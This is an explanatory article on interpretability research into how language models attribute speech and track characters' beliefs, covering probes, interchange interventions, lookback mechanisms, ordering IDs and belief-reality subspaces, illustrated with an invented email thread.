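# How language models track who said what and who knows what in conversations and email threads

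## What a model must keep track of, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies build such models into assistants that summarise meetings, draft replies to email and answer questions about group chats. These texts have several authors, and to act on them correctly, a reader has to know who said what, to whom, and who else could have heard it. Researchers study how well language models do this by testing the answers they give and by examining the numbers inside a model while it processes a text.

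A short invented email thread contains most of the difficulties. In message 1, Priya writes to Tom and Lena, "Please send me the Q3 budget." In message 2, Tom tells only Lena about a 10% cut to that budget. In message 3, Lena writes to Priya and Omar, "Omar, can you send it? Priya needs it by Friday." Priya's message is quoted underneath.

Speaker attribution is the task of connecting an utterance, request or claim to the person who made it. Priya asked Tom and Lena for the budget, and Lena asked Omar for it. A summary that combines the two ("Priya asked Omar for the budget") describes a request that nobody made. Quoted text makes the task harder. The words "Please send me the Q3 budget" appear in Priya's message and again inside Lena's, and "me" means Priya both times. A program that credited everything in message 3 to its sender would wrongly report that Lena asked for the budget on her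 own behalf. Quotation attribution is speaker attribution for quoted speech inside a longer text, such as a novel.

The deadline raises a separate question, because Lena wrote "Friday" but presented it as Priya's need. Priya's message contains no date. She may have mentioned Friday to Lena on the phone, or Lena may have guessed. A careful summary would keep both names and say that, according to Lena, Priya needs the budget by Friday.

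The model must also track whom Lena is addressing. Message 3 goes to both Omar and Priya, but "you" means only Omar, and Priya appears in the third person. This problem rarely comes up in a conversation between two people, because the listener is whoever is not speaking. Sapkota, Shah and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 70 articles on systems that converse with several people at once. Their paper, *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, treats the choice of addressee as a research problem of its own. They also point to overlapping utterances and parallel threads as reasons group conversation is hard to interpret.

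The last question is who knows about the cut. Tom and Lena do, but Priya and Omar could not have learned about it from the thread. Tom did not receive message 3, so as far as the thread shows, he does not know that Lena has passed the request on to Omar. These are examples of information asymmetry, where some participants have received information that others have not. Belief tracking means working out what each person takes to be true, given what that person saw, heard or learned from others.

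A model can get one of these questions right and another wrong. It might correctly name the sender of every message and still draft a reply to Priya that mentions the cut as though she already knew about it. Whether or not Lena would mind, an assistant can't handle the matter sensibly unless it has kept track of who received message 2.

Research on group conversation has given this last question less attention than one might expect. When Sapkota and colleagues cover participants' states of mind, they list the recognition of emotion, engagement, personality and conversational intention, but not what a participant has had the chance to learn. They name theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's mental states, as a direction for future work. Most of the tests researchers use for theory of mind are derived from developmental psychology.

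The best known is the Sally-Anne test. A child watches a doll, Sally, put a marble in her basket and leave. While Sally is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally thinks the marble is still there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble actually is. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of the 27 typically developing children in their study answered correctly; children under four usually do not. Priya is in a similar position, but whereas Sally holds a false belief, Priya may have no figure for the budget in mind, in which case the correct answer is that she does not know.

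Recent language models often pass the classic version of the test, but it is less clear how, since the test is famous and their training data very likely includes descriptions of it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models solve such tasks systematically or rely on superficial statistical associations. The two are hard to distinguish from a model's answers alone, which is one reason to look inside it.

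### What the model receives

A person reading the thread in a mail program sees three messages, each with a sender and a list of recipients. For the model, software joins the messages into a single text and splits it into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Priya" at the top of message 1 and "Priya" in "Priya needs it by Friday" both become part of this sequence, and only their positions and the surrounding text indicate that the first is the message's author and the second is someone being discussed.

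The sequence may also contain messages that some participants have not seen. An assistant working from Lena's mailbox would receive all three messages, with Tom's news about the cut between a message Priya wrote and one she received. An assistant working from Omar's mailbox would receive only message 3 and the quotation. People ordinarily start from what has reached them, but the model starts from whatever the software has put into the sequence and must work out which part of it was available to each participant.

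### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in a long survey of research on the internal workings of models. A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, and every layer reads and updates it. With *h* standing for the vectors and a subscript for the layer, the update is

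*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attn(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLP(*h*′ₗ)

where *h*′ₗ is the vector after the attention step has made its addition. Since layers add to the vector, information that an early layer writes can persist until a much later layer needs it.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector separately, while the attention term moves information between tokens. So if the vector for "it" in Lena's message comes to contain anything about the Q3 budget, that information must have arrived through attention.

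The attention step consists of many attention heads running side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for that token. The head then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it by taking dot products, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A larger dot product gives the other token a larger share of attention. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2), the dot products are 2 and 0. The head turns these into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their total, which gives about 0.88 and 0.12 (real models first scale the products down by a constant). It then mixes the two tokens' values using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream of the token whose query it used. In message 1, a head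 could in principle link "me" to "Priya" if the query at "me" matched the key at the sender's name.

In the models discussed here, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When the model processes message 2, nobody has asked yet who knows about the cut, so the model has to store whatever it will need to answer that question where a later token can find it. Prakash and colleagues found that models do this in short stories with what they call a lookback, in which a later token uses a pointer to find a matching address earlier in the text and fetch the information stored beside it.

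A single number in a vector seldom stands for a single thing. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for such information in directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers in a vector. A subspace is a small set of directions that carries one kind of information. For example, the part of the vector (3, 1) that lies along the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2), and the remainder is (1, −1). If that direction encoded whether a person had received a message, (2, 2) would carry that fact and (1, −1) would carry everything else.

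### Probes and interventions

Suppose researchers suspect that a model represents whether Priya has heard about the cut. They could write several hundred threads, with Priya receiving the news in half of them, and record the residual stream at one chosen token and layer for each thread. They would then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. A linear probe multiplies the recorded vector by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. If the probe sorts new threads correctly, the vectors contain the information or something correlated with it.

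In the threads where Priya knows the news, her name might be closer to it, and the probe might have learned to detect that distance rather than what she knows. A sufficiently complex probe can also succeed by fitting noise. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, a control task in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and compare its performance with that of the probe trained on the real labels.

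Even a probe that passes this check may detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. The experiments he reviews had mixed results. One team used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that tested number agreement, which suggests that the probe had found information the model uses. Other researchers concluded that probes do not always identify features the model relies on.

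Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that shows the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. The network takes three numbers and outputs their sum. It computes three internal values: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input by itself. The output copies the second value and gives the others a weight of zero. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the internal values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read the partial sum, 1 + 2, from the first internal value with perfect accuracy, even though that value plays no part in producing the answer.

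An interchange intervention exposes this. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. Suppose a network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. Researchers could run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then replace the partial sum in the first run with the partial sum from the second, which is 9. The first run's output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network with the unused partial sum, the same swap leaves the output at 6.

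The output of 12 is good evidence because the two inputs normally give 6 and 15, so the network would be unlikely to produce 12 unless the copied activation served as the partial sum. In their toy example, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With a real language model, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the model's answer matches the prediction.

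The procedure also works on text. In one test, Prakash and colleagues gave a model a story in which David fills a bottle with beer, then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model answered "unknown" because Bob is not in the story. A second version was identical except that Bob fills the bottle. When the researchers copied the residual stream for Bob's name from the second version into the first, the answer changed to "beer", even though the written story still named David. This shows that the model uses information stored at the character's name. It does not show what form that information takes, because the researchers copied the entire vector.

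To narrow that down, researchers can swap a subspace and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The earlier vector, (3, 1), had the part (2, 2) along the direction (1, 1). A second vector, (4, −2), splits into (1, 1) along that direction and a remainder of (3, −3). Putting the first vector's part into the second gives (2, 2) + (3, −3) = (5, −1). If the direction encodes whether someone has received a message, and the model uses it, the answer should now follow the first text on that fact and the second text on everything else. Researchers also test probes this way, by swapping the directions a probe reads and checking whether the model's answer changes.

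A related technique deletes the part along the direction, leaving (1, −1) from the original (3, 1), and measures how much the model's performance drops. A drop suggests that the model uses the deleted information, provided the deletion did not also damage other information. An unchanged score is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in a second place, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the information is unused. They also report that a circuit, a set of components identified as producing some behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a representation on the texts tested but miss other routes to the same answer. The finding may also not hold for other models.

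Interventions also depend on well-matched pairs of texts. A pair is easy to write for the email thread. Tom sends message 2 to Lena alone in one version and copies in Priya in the other, and the question in both is whether Priya knows about the cut. Longer texts are harder to match, because a change in who heard what at the start should also change what people say later. Prakash and colleagues had this problem with an existing set of stories. In one, opening a gate releases water and a flood follows, so the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. They wrote simpler stories in which they could change a name, an object or a drink independently. Long outputs are also difficult to study, because most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain the choice of a single token, and a meeting summary may run to hundreds. So much of the evidence about internal mechanisms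 comes from stories a few sentences long, and researchers have mostly had to judge models by their answers for novels, meetings and workplace threads.

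## How models look up a character's belief in short stories

Prakash and colleagues call their collection of stories CausalToM, where "ToM" stands for theory of mind. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In a typical one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers then ask a language model what one character believes is in one of the containers.

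Carla filled the cup herself, so she believes it contains coffee. The correct answer for Bob's belief is "unknown", because the story gives no sign that he saw her fill it. Nobody refills a container in these stories, so a character's belief is either correct or missing. Bob's position is therefore closer to Priya's than to Sally's.

The prompt also includes instructions before each story, which explain that a character forms a belief only by performing or observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" for a character who has no belief about the container. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email thread is unlikely to include such instructions. The experiments therefore show how a model applies these rules when they are given, but not whether it would apply them unprompted.

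The researchers tested fifteen models in ten runs of 100 stories each. Three models scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.2% of questions correctly without these sentences and 92.3% with them. The larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 88.3% without them and 97% with them, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96.2% and 91.2%, respectively. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Many of the other models did much worse when the stories included these sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 72.2% to 31.0%.

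Prakash and colleagues studied the three successful models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to find out how a model reaches a right answer, but the account below therefore describes only successes.

To get a precise prediction for each experiment, the researchers wrote their hypothesis as a small program with named variables, such as "the drink's place in the order", and matched each variable to a location in the model. They then copied a variable's value from one run of the program into another, and copied the corresponding activations from one run of the model into another. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the program and the model give the same output after this swap. The researchers repeated each swap at every layer of the model, which gives a curve showing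 where the swap has the predicted effect.

### The parts of a lookback

A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of the ticket to the coat and gives the owner the other half, which has the same number. When the owner returns, the attendant matches the numbers to find the right coat. The number corresponds to the source reference, the half on the coat to the address, the owner's half to the pointer, and the coat to the payload.

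In a transformer, attention copies the source reference from the token where it originates to two other tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the recalled token, is the address. It sits in that token's residual stream alongside the payload, the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later token, called the lookback token, is the pointer. An attention head at the lookback token computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address. The pointer and the address need not be identical, as long as the head's learned matrices turn them into a query and a key with a large dot product. The head then gives the recalled token most of its attention and copies the payload to the lookback token.

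Prakash and colleagues suggest that training produces this arrangement because a model reads the story before the question. It can store information next to an address and build a pointer only when a question requires one.

Lookbacks resemble induction heads, a type of attention head that earlier researchers found in transformers. An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Omar Haddad" and later "Omar" again, the head at the second "Omar" finds the token that followed the first one and raises the probability of "Haddad". The model must store a record at "Haddad" that "Omar" came before it, but the second "Omar" needs nothing copied from the first because it is the same word. In a lookback, the model copies a reference to both the token that holds the information and the later token that retrieves it. This reference can be more abstract than a word, and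 in CausalToM it is a position in an order.

### Ordering IDs

The idea that models keep track of such places comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They studied binding, the internal link between an entity and what belongs to it. Their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the model had to complete "Box Z contains the".

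Dai and colleagues recorded the activation for the box's letter in the final question of 1,000 such texts. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly around layer 8, they found a direction along which the boxes were arranged in order of appearance, regardless of their letters. They called this information the ordering ID.

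To test whether the model uses it, they moved the first box's activation along that direction:

*x*′ = *x* + α*B*ᵀ(*Bx* + β*v*)

Here *x* is the original activation and *x*′ is the edited one. The matrix *B* picks out the part of the activation that lies in the chosen subspace, and its transpose *B*ᵀ turns the result back into a full-length vector. The value *v* is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α sets the strength of the edit. In one example, one step changed the answer for Box Z from "coffee" to "stone", the next object in the list, and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", but four, five and six steps gave the expected objects. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay inside a range or jump over one.

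The direction tracks the order in which the boxes appear rather than how far into the text they come. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the beginning, which pushes every box later without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated highly with the order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. In another test, they rewrote the texts so that each object and box appeared near each other with no stated connection. The object's value along the direction still correlated strongly with the box's, only slightly less than before. The ordering ID therefore records mainly that two things came first, and little about how they are related.

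Dai and colleagues looked only at the activation in the question, so their results do not explain how a model assigns the order while reading, or which parts of the network later use it. Prakash and colleagues address both points. In their account, the model assigns separate ordering IDs to characters, objects and states. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first state, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second in their category.

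### One question, from start to finish

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers. The layer numbers below show where a swap had the effect the researchers' program predicted. They are approximate, and some overlap.

In layers 20–34, the vectors for the names and containers contain the ordering IDs. The vector for "Carla" contains the ID for the second character, and the vector for "cup" contains the ID for the second object.

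By layers 33–38, copies of these codes have reached the drinks. The vector for "beer" now contains the codes for first character and first object, which together form an address, and the code for first state. The vector for "coffee" contains the codes for second character, second object and second state. Each drink comes after its character and container in the text, so attention can copy their codes to it.

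The question mentions Carla and the cup again. The model passes their ordering IDs through these two words to the final token, the colon after "Answer", where by layer 34 they form a pointer to the second character and second object. This pointer matches only the address at "coffee". The match, called the binding lookback, retrieves the code for the second state. The model has now identified which drink is the answer but has not yet brought the word "coffee" to the final token.

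That code stays at the final token through layers 34–52 and serves as the pointer for another lookup, the answer lookback. Between layers 52 and 56, this lookup matches the pointer to the same code at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second object. Neither drink has that address, and the model answers "unknown". The program Prakash and colleagues published covers only the two cases where an address matches, so it does not specify how the model gets from a failed match to that answer.

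Questions of this kind still matter to the argument. In every CausalToM story, the first character uses the first container and the first drink, so a model that ignored the characters could answer "coffee" for the cup and be wrong only when the question was about Bob. In separate experiments, the researchers started from questions whose answer was "unknown" and swapped only the ordering ID of the character in the question. The answer changed to the name of a drink. Swapping the ordering ID of the container in the question had the same effect, so both IDs affect the lookup.

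### What the swaps rule out

The clearest evidence comes from a pair of stories. In the original story above, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the counterfactual story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. For both stories, the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Without any intervention, it answers "coffee" for the original and "tea" for the counterfactual.

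When the researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. By that point the residual stream at the final token already contained the word itself, so copying it also copied the word.

When they made the same swap at a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". Neither run gives that answer without the swap, and "beer" does not occur in the counterfactual story at all. The correct drink comes first in the counterfactual story, so the copied vector contained the ordering ID for the first state, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

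The answer "beer" is what a vector containing a place in the order would produce, and it rules out several other possible contents. If the vector had already held the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had held something like "whatever Carla put in the cup", the model would have looked for Carla's drink in the original story and answered "coffee", since the question was the same in both runs. Confusion caused by the swap does not explain why the same procedure gives "beer" in one range of layers and "tea" in a later one. A confused model might name "beer" because it is the only other drink in the original story, but it would probably give a mixture of answers.

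Another experiment tested whether the drinks hold the addresses. Prakash and colleagues used two stories that differed only in the order of the two sentences. They replaced the vector for "beer" in the original run with the vector for "beer" in the reversed run, and did the same for "coffee". Because each vector replaced one for the same word, the swap changed only the information the word had picked up from the story. After the swap, "beer" carried the address for the second character and second object, so the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. It did, most reliably when the swap took place in layers 33–38.

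To test the source reference, the researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and containers with those from a story told in the opposite order. This is like changing the number before the cloakroom attendant makes out the ticket. Both halves change but still match, so the owner gets the right coat. The program therefore predicts that the answer will stay "coffee", and the swap did not redirect the model to the other drink. The researchers then repeated the swap while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed. This kept the old addresses but changed the pointer, and the model answered "beer". The effect appeared in layers 20–34. If the vectors at the characters and containers had affected only the pointer, the first swap should also have changed the answer.

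All these swaps replaced whole vectors, which contain much else besides ordering IDs. To narrow them down, the researchers collected activations from 500 samples, split them into separate directions and trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones, to select the directions that mattered. They then replaced only the selected part:

*h*new = *Wh*c + (*I* − *W*)*h*o

*W* keeps the selected part of the counterfactual activation, *h*c, and *I* − *W* keeps the rest of the original, *h*o. In the first version of the paper, the subspace for the addresses and payload at the drinks had 14 dimensions, and the subspace for the source reference at the names and containers had 167. The full activation vector has several thousand.

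The training rewarded directions that made the predicted answer more likely, so the search might have found directions that force the answer but aren't the ones the model normally uses. The researchers held out 80 samples to check the result. A more reassuring check was swapping whole vectors at the final token, which involves no search and gave the same pattern of answers as the subspace swaps.

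### When one character can see the other

Some of the stories end by stating who can see whom, for instance that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob now knows what is in the cup, so the right answer to the question about him changes from "unknown" to "coffee". His own pointer (first character, second object) still matches neither drink, so the model needs some way to connect him with what Carla did.

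Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the model retrieves information about the character Bob observed.

The experiments used pairs of stories that differed in whether the character the question asks about could see the other character. The researchers copied activations from the story with visibility into the one without and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying only the activations for the visibility sentence worked in layers 10–23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither worked alone in layers 24–31, but copying both together worked at every layer after the tenth. According to Prakash and colleagues,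 copying one set fails in those middle layers because changing only one of the two copies leaves the pointer and address mismatched.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback. The three swaps do not distinguish between a pointer and a simple transfer, in which the model moves the information from the visibility sentence to the question over several layers. Halfway through such a transfer, each place would hold some of the information, so a researcher would again have to copy both parts to change the answer. In the answer lookback, by contrast, the pointer swap produced a word that a simple transfer could not have produced.

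The researchers acknowledge that the payload is also uncertain. They think it is probably the observed character's ordering ID, which would let the model look up that character's drink as if the question were about her. But with only two characters, "the second character" and "the other character" always refer to the same person, so a swap can't show which of the two the payload encodes.

The story has two sentences about visibility. The researchers also blocked attention from the second to the sentence about the observed character's action, to the first visibility sentence, or to both. Each block reduced the model's accuracy under the intervention. Some of the loss in the early layers occurs because the second visibility sentence mentions both characters, so the model must retrieve their ordering IDs there. But accuracy remained low beyond layer 15, by which point those IDs should have formed,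 especially when the researchers blocked both earlier sentences. They infer that the model also retrieves other necessary information from the earlier text at this sentence, though their appendix on the subject describes the conclusion as speculation.

### Other stories, other models and wrong answers

All CausalToM stories come from four templates, filled in from lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 states. A mechanism found in them might be specific to those templates. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some of the experiments with BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories that includes false beliefs.

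In one test, the original story had two possible states, "oat milk" first and "almond milk" second, and the correct answer was "almond milk". In the counterfactual story, the correct answer was the first state, "thrilling plot". Copying the final token's vector from the counterfactual into the original in layers 33–51 changed the model's answer to "oat milk". Since the two stories had almost nothing in common, the vector more plausibly encoded "first" than anything about milk or plots.

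The layers at which swaps worked in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were close to those for CausalToM:

| What the researchers swapped | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, changing the answer to the original story's other state | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, changing the answer to the counterfactual's | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Later tokens only | after 31 | after 26 |

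Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because the stories are hard to pair and they could not reproduce every experiment with them. The final token held the code for the correct state in both sets of stories, but the subspaces that carried it differed significantly. A tool that read ordering IDs from restaurant stories might therefore fail on other kinds of text, even if the model handled both in a similar way.

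Unlike CausalToM, BigToM has false-belief questions, which require the model to give a character's version of events when it differs from the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) builds on the lookback account to study how a model holds the value it attributes to a character and selects whose version to read out.

The researchers also ran the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 samples each. The results were similar, and they concluded that both models use the same lookbacks. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model. However, the researchers swapped only whole vectors in these two models because the subspace experiments would have required too much computation, so the results don't establish that the codes occupy similarly small subspaces in all three.

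With three characters, three objects and three states, all three models could still answer questions when the story contained nothing about visibility, but none could do so consistently when it did. The researchers ran interventions only on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and only on the stories without visibility, where they again found the binding and answer lookbacks. They therefore did not test the visibility lookback with more than two characters, though meetings and group chats often have more. Models may also have other ways to find a bound item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one in which a pointer leads directly back to the word it came from.

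*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) helps fill another gap left by the restriction to correct answers. It examines the wrong answers that two more recent models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, give to questions about nested beliefs. "What does Tom think Omar knows?" is a second-order question, and each further "thinks that" adds an order. Most wrong answers to second-order questions gave the belief of the last person named. In this example, that would mean reporting what Omar actually knows, although Tom never saw Lena's message to Omar. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the correct answer to a shorter version of the question that stopped at an earlier person.

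The study then hid individual paragraphs from the models' attention. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event lowered the answer's log probability by 12 to 17, making the answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When a model had answered a shorter version of the question, hiding that paragraph had little effect. Instead, the paragraph that supported the shorter version had the largest effect in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. So in these errors the models were using evidence from the story, but for the wrong person's perspective. A pointer that matched the wrong address would produce errors like these, although hiding a paragraph cannot show whether a pointer is involved.

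### From characters to authors

In CausalToM stories, characters such as Bob and Carla fill containers but never speak or write messages, so the model never has to work out whose words it is reading. Any claim that models use lookbacks to track who said what is therefore an inference from these experiments.

A model might link Priya to her request for the budget in the way it links Carla to her coffee. Dai and colleagues provide some support for this. They found similar effects when they replaced the boxes with people who sold, moved, pushed or brought things, so ordering IDs are not specific to containers.

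An email thread is less orderly than the story of Bob and Carla, who each act once and appear in the same order as the drinks. Lena receives messages 1 and 2 and writes message 3, which repeats Priya's words. A code for "second person" would not indicate whether Lena had written a message or received it. Later work suggests that models may encode more than order. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used texts in which each entity had several attributes and several relations, and found that a small subspace contained both an index for the entity and an index for the relation. If "wrote" and "received" had separate indices, a model could tell Lena's two roles apart, but the study did not test this with messages.

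The direction of the question may also matter. CausalToM questions give a character and an object and ask for the state, whereas "Who asked for the budget?" gives the content and asks for the person. Dai and colleagues say they did not test the equivalent question, finding the box when given the object.

The pointer swap could be adapted to test whether a model represents the authors in a thread by their order. In one thread, Priya asks for the budget and then Tom asks for the invoice. In another, Omar asks for the invoice and then Lena asks for the budget. The model is asked who requested the invoice in each thread, and the correct answers are Tom and Omar. If it represents authors by order, copying the final token's vector from the second thread into the first should, at the right layers, change the answer from "Tom" to "Priya", because Priya and Omar each wrote first. Prakash and colleagues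 did not run this kind of experiment.

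## How models keep beliefs and reported speech apart from fact

A model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." should answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what color the cup is. Beliefs never conflict with the facts this way in CausalToM stories, but they often do in email threads. If Omar has not heard that the Q3 budget was cut and writes that it is unchanged, a summary for Lena should report that as Omar's view without presenting it as true.

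In a July 2026 preprint, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han examine how models keep what someone believes apart from what is true. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a second preprint by the same researchers that month, extends the work to other sentences that describe something besides the present facts, such as what a painting shows, what used to be true or what someone said.

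Their account describes two subspaces. The value slot holds an attributed value, such as the colour Anna believes the cup to be. The router, at the end of the question, selects which version the model reports, in this case the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its actual colour.

### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping whole vectors would not separate these two parts, because one vector can contain both. The researchers therefore used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns which subspace to swap. Geiger and four co-authors introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

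To find where a model represents Anna's belief, researchers write pairs of texts that differ in the colour. In one, Anna believes the cup is blue, and in the other, called the donor, she believes it is red. They choose a token, a layer and a number of directions, and run the model on both texts. They then replace the part of the "blue" vector along those directions with the same part of the "red" vector. Prakash and colleagues made the same kind of swap, but they trained a mask to choose from directions they had already computed, whereas DAS learns the directions.

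The directions are arbitrary at first, and the swap may do nothing. The search calculates how small changes to the directions would affect the probability of the answer "red", adjusts the directions to raise that probability, and repeats. In the second preprint this took about 150 rounds. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then try the swap on texts that the search did not use. If the answer changes to the donor's colour, the subspace controls the answer.

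In the original version of DAS, researchers had to find the right number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that also learns this number.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue," or leave the reader to infer it. In another of the researchers' texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The reader has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Omar's remark about the budget would be a stated belief, while the reader has to infer what Priya knows about the cut from who received message 2.

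Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, and models trained further to follow instructions. In the base models, each subspace had 74–97% as much control over the other kind of belief as over its own, while a random subspace had none. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the stated-belief subspace had only 47% as much control over inferred beliefs as over stated ones, while the inferred-belief subspace had 89% as much control over stated beliefs as over inferred ones.

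The researchers call this "one representation" to a first approximation, but the two subspaces only partly overlap. Each has eight directions, about three of which have a counterpart in the other subspace, and even the closest counterparts are 54–58 degrees apart. The researchers think the rest of the inferred-belief subspace relates to the extra work of inference.

That extra work depends on what the text says about who saw what. When the researchers changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the other painter's colour in 99% of cases, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B did so about as often. For stated beliefs, adding a sentence about visibility left the answer unchanged in every case for the Qwen models and in 95% of cases for Mistral. Because these experiments changed the text, they don't show which model components use the visibility sentence.

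People in a thread may also state a view and later receive news that contradicts it. The researchers tested a version of this on GPT-4o mini with 80 items. When a character saw an event that contradicted their earlier stated belief about a colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When the character did not see the event, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time, so in up to 16% of cases it may have treated the character as knowing about the event. When the text repeated the belief after the character saw the event, the model always went back to the stated colour.

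### Ruling out recency and copying

A model could answer many of these questions correctly without tracking anyone's belief, for example by repeating the last colour in the text, or the only one.

The researchers randomised the order of events to detect the first shortcut and compared accuracy between the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% of the visibility questions correctly overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders, which suggests that it often relied on recency. The researchers put two different colours in the text to block the second shortcut. On questions about one person's view of another's belief, a 3B model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. It scored below the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random because it tended to report the actual colour.

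With these controls in place, three models of about 3B parameters failed the visibility test, and three 7B models passed it whichever order the sentences came in. The models came from five families, but only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the apparent threshold between 3B and 7B may partly reflect differences between families. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3B model reached 87% on the visibility questions regardless of order. On questions where belief and fact conflict, however, worked examples taught it to follow the order of the sentences.

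### One slot, but different routers

The researchers then returned to texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. They asked the model to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". Models usually completed the last of these with the actual colour. Base models needed a few worked examples to do the task reliably, and the researchers worded the examples differently from the test items so that the model could not copy a pattern.

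A subspace trained on belief answers had 89–95% of its usual control over factual ones, which suggests that the value slot does not also record that a colour is only a belief. The paper gives the same range for transfer from facts to beliefs, although the figure for OLMo-2-7B was 85%. The result held at five layers of the 7B Qwen model, and in the 14B Qwen model with materials in place of colours.

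So the slot holds the colour but doesn't control whether the model treats it as a belief or a fact. That distinction is still present at the same token, where a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly distinguished belief sentences from factual ones.

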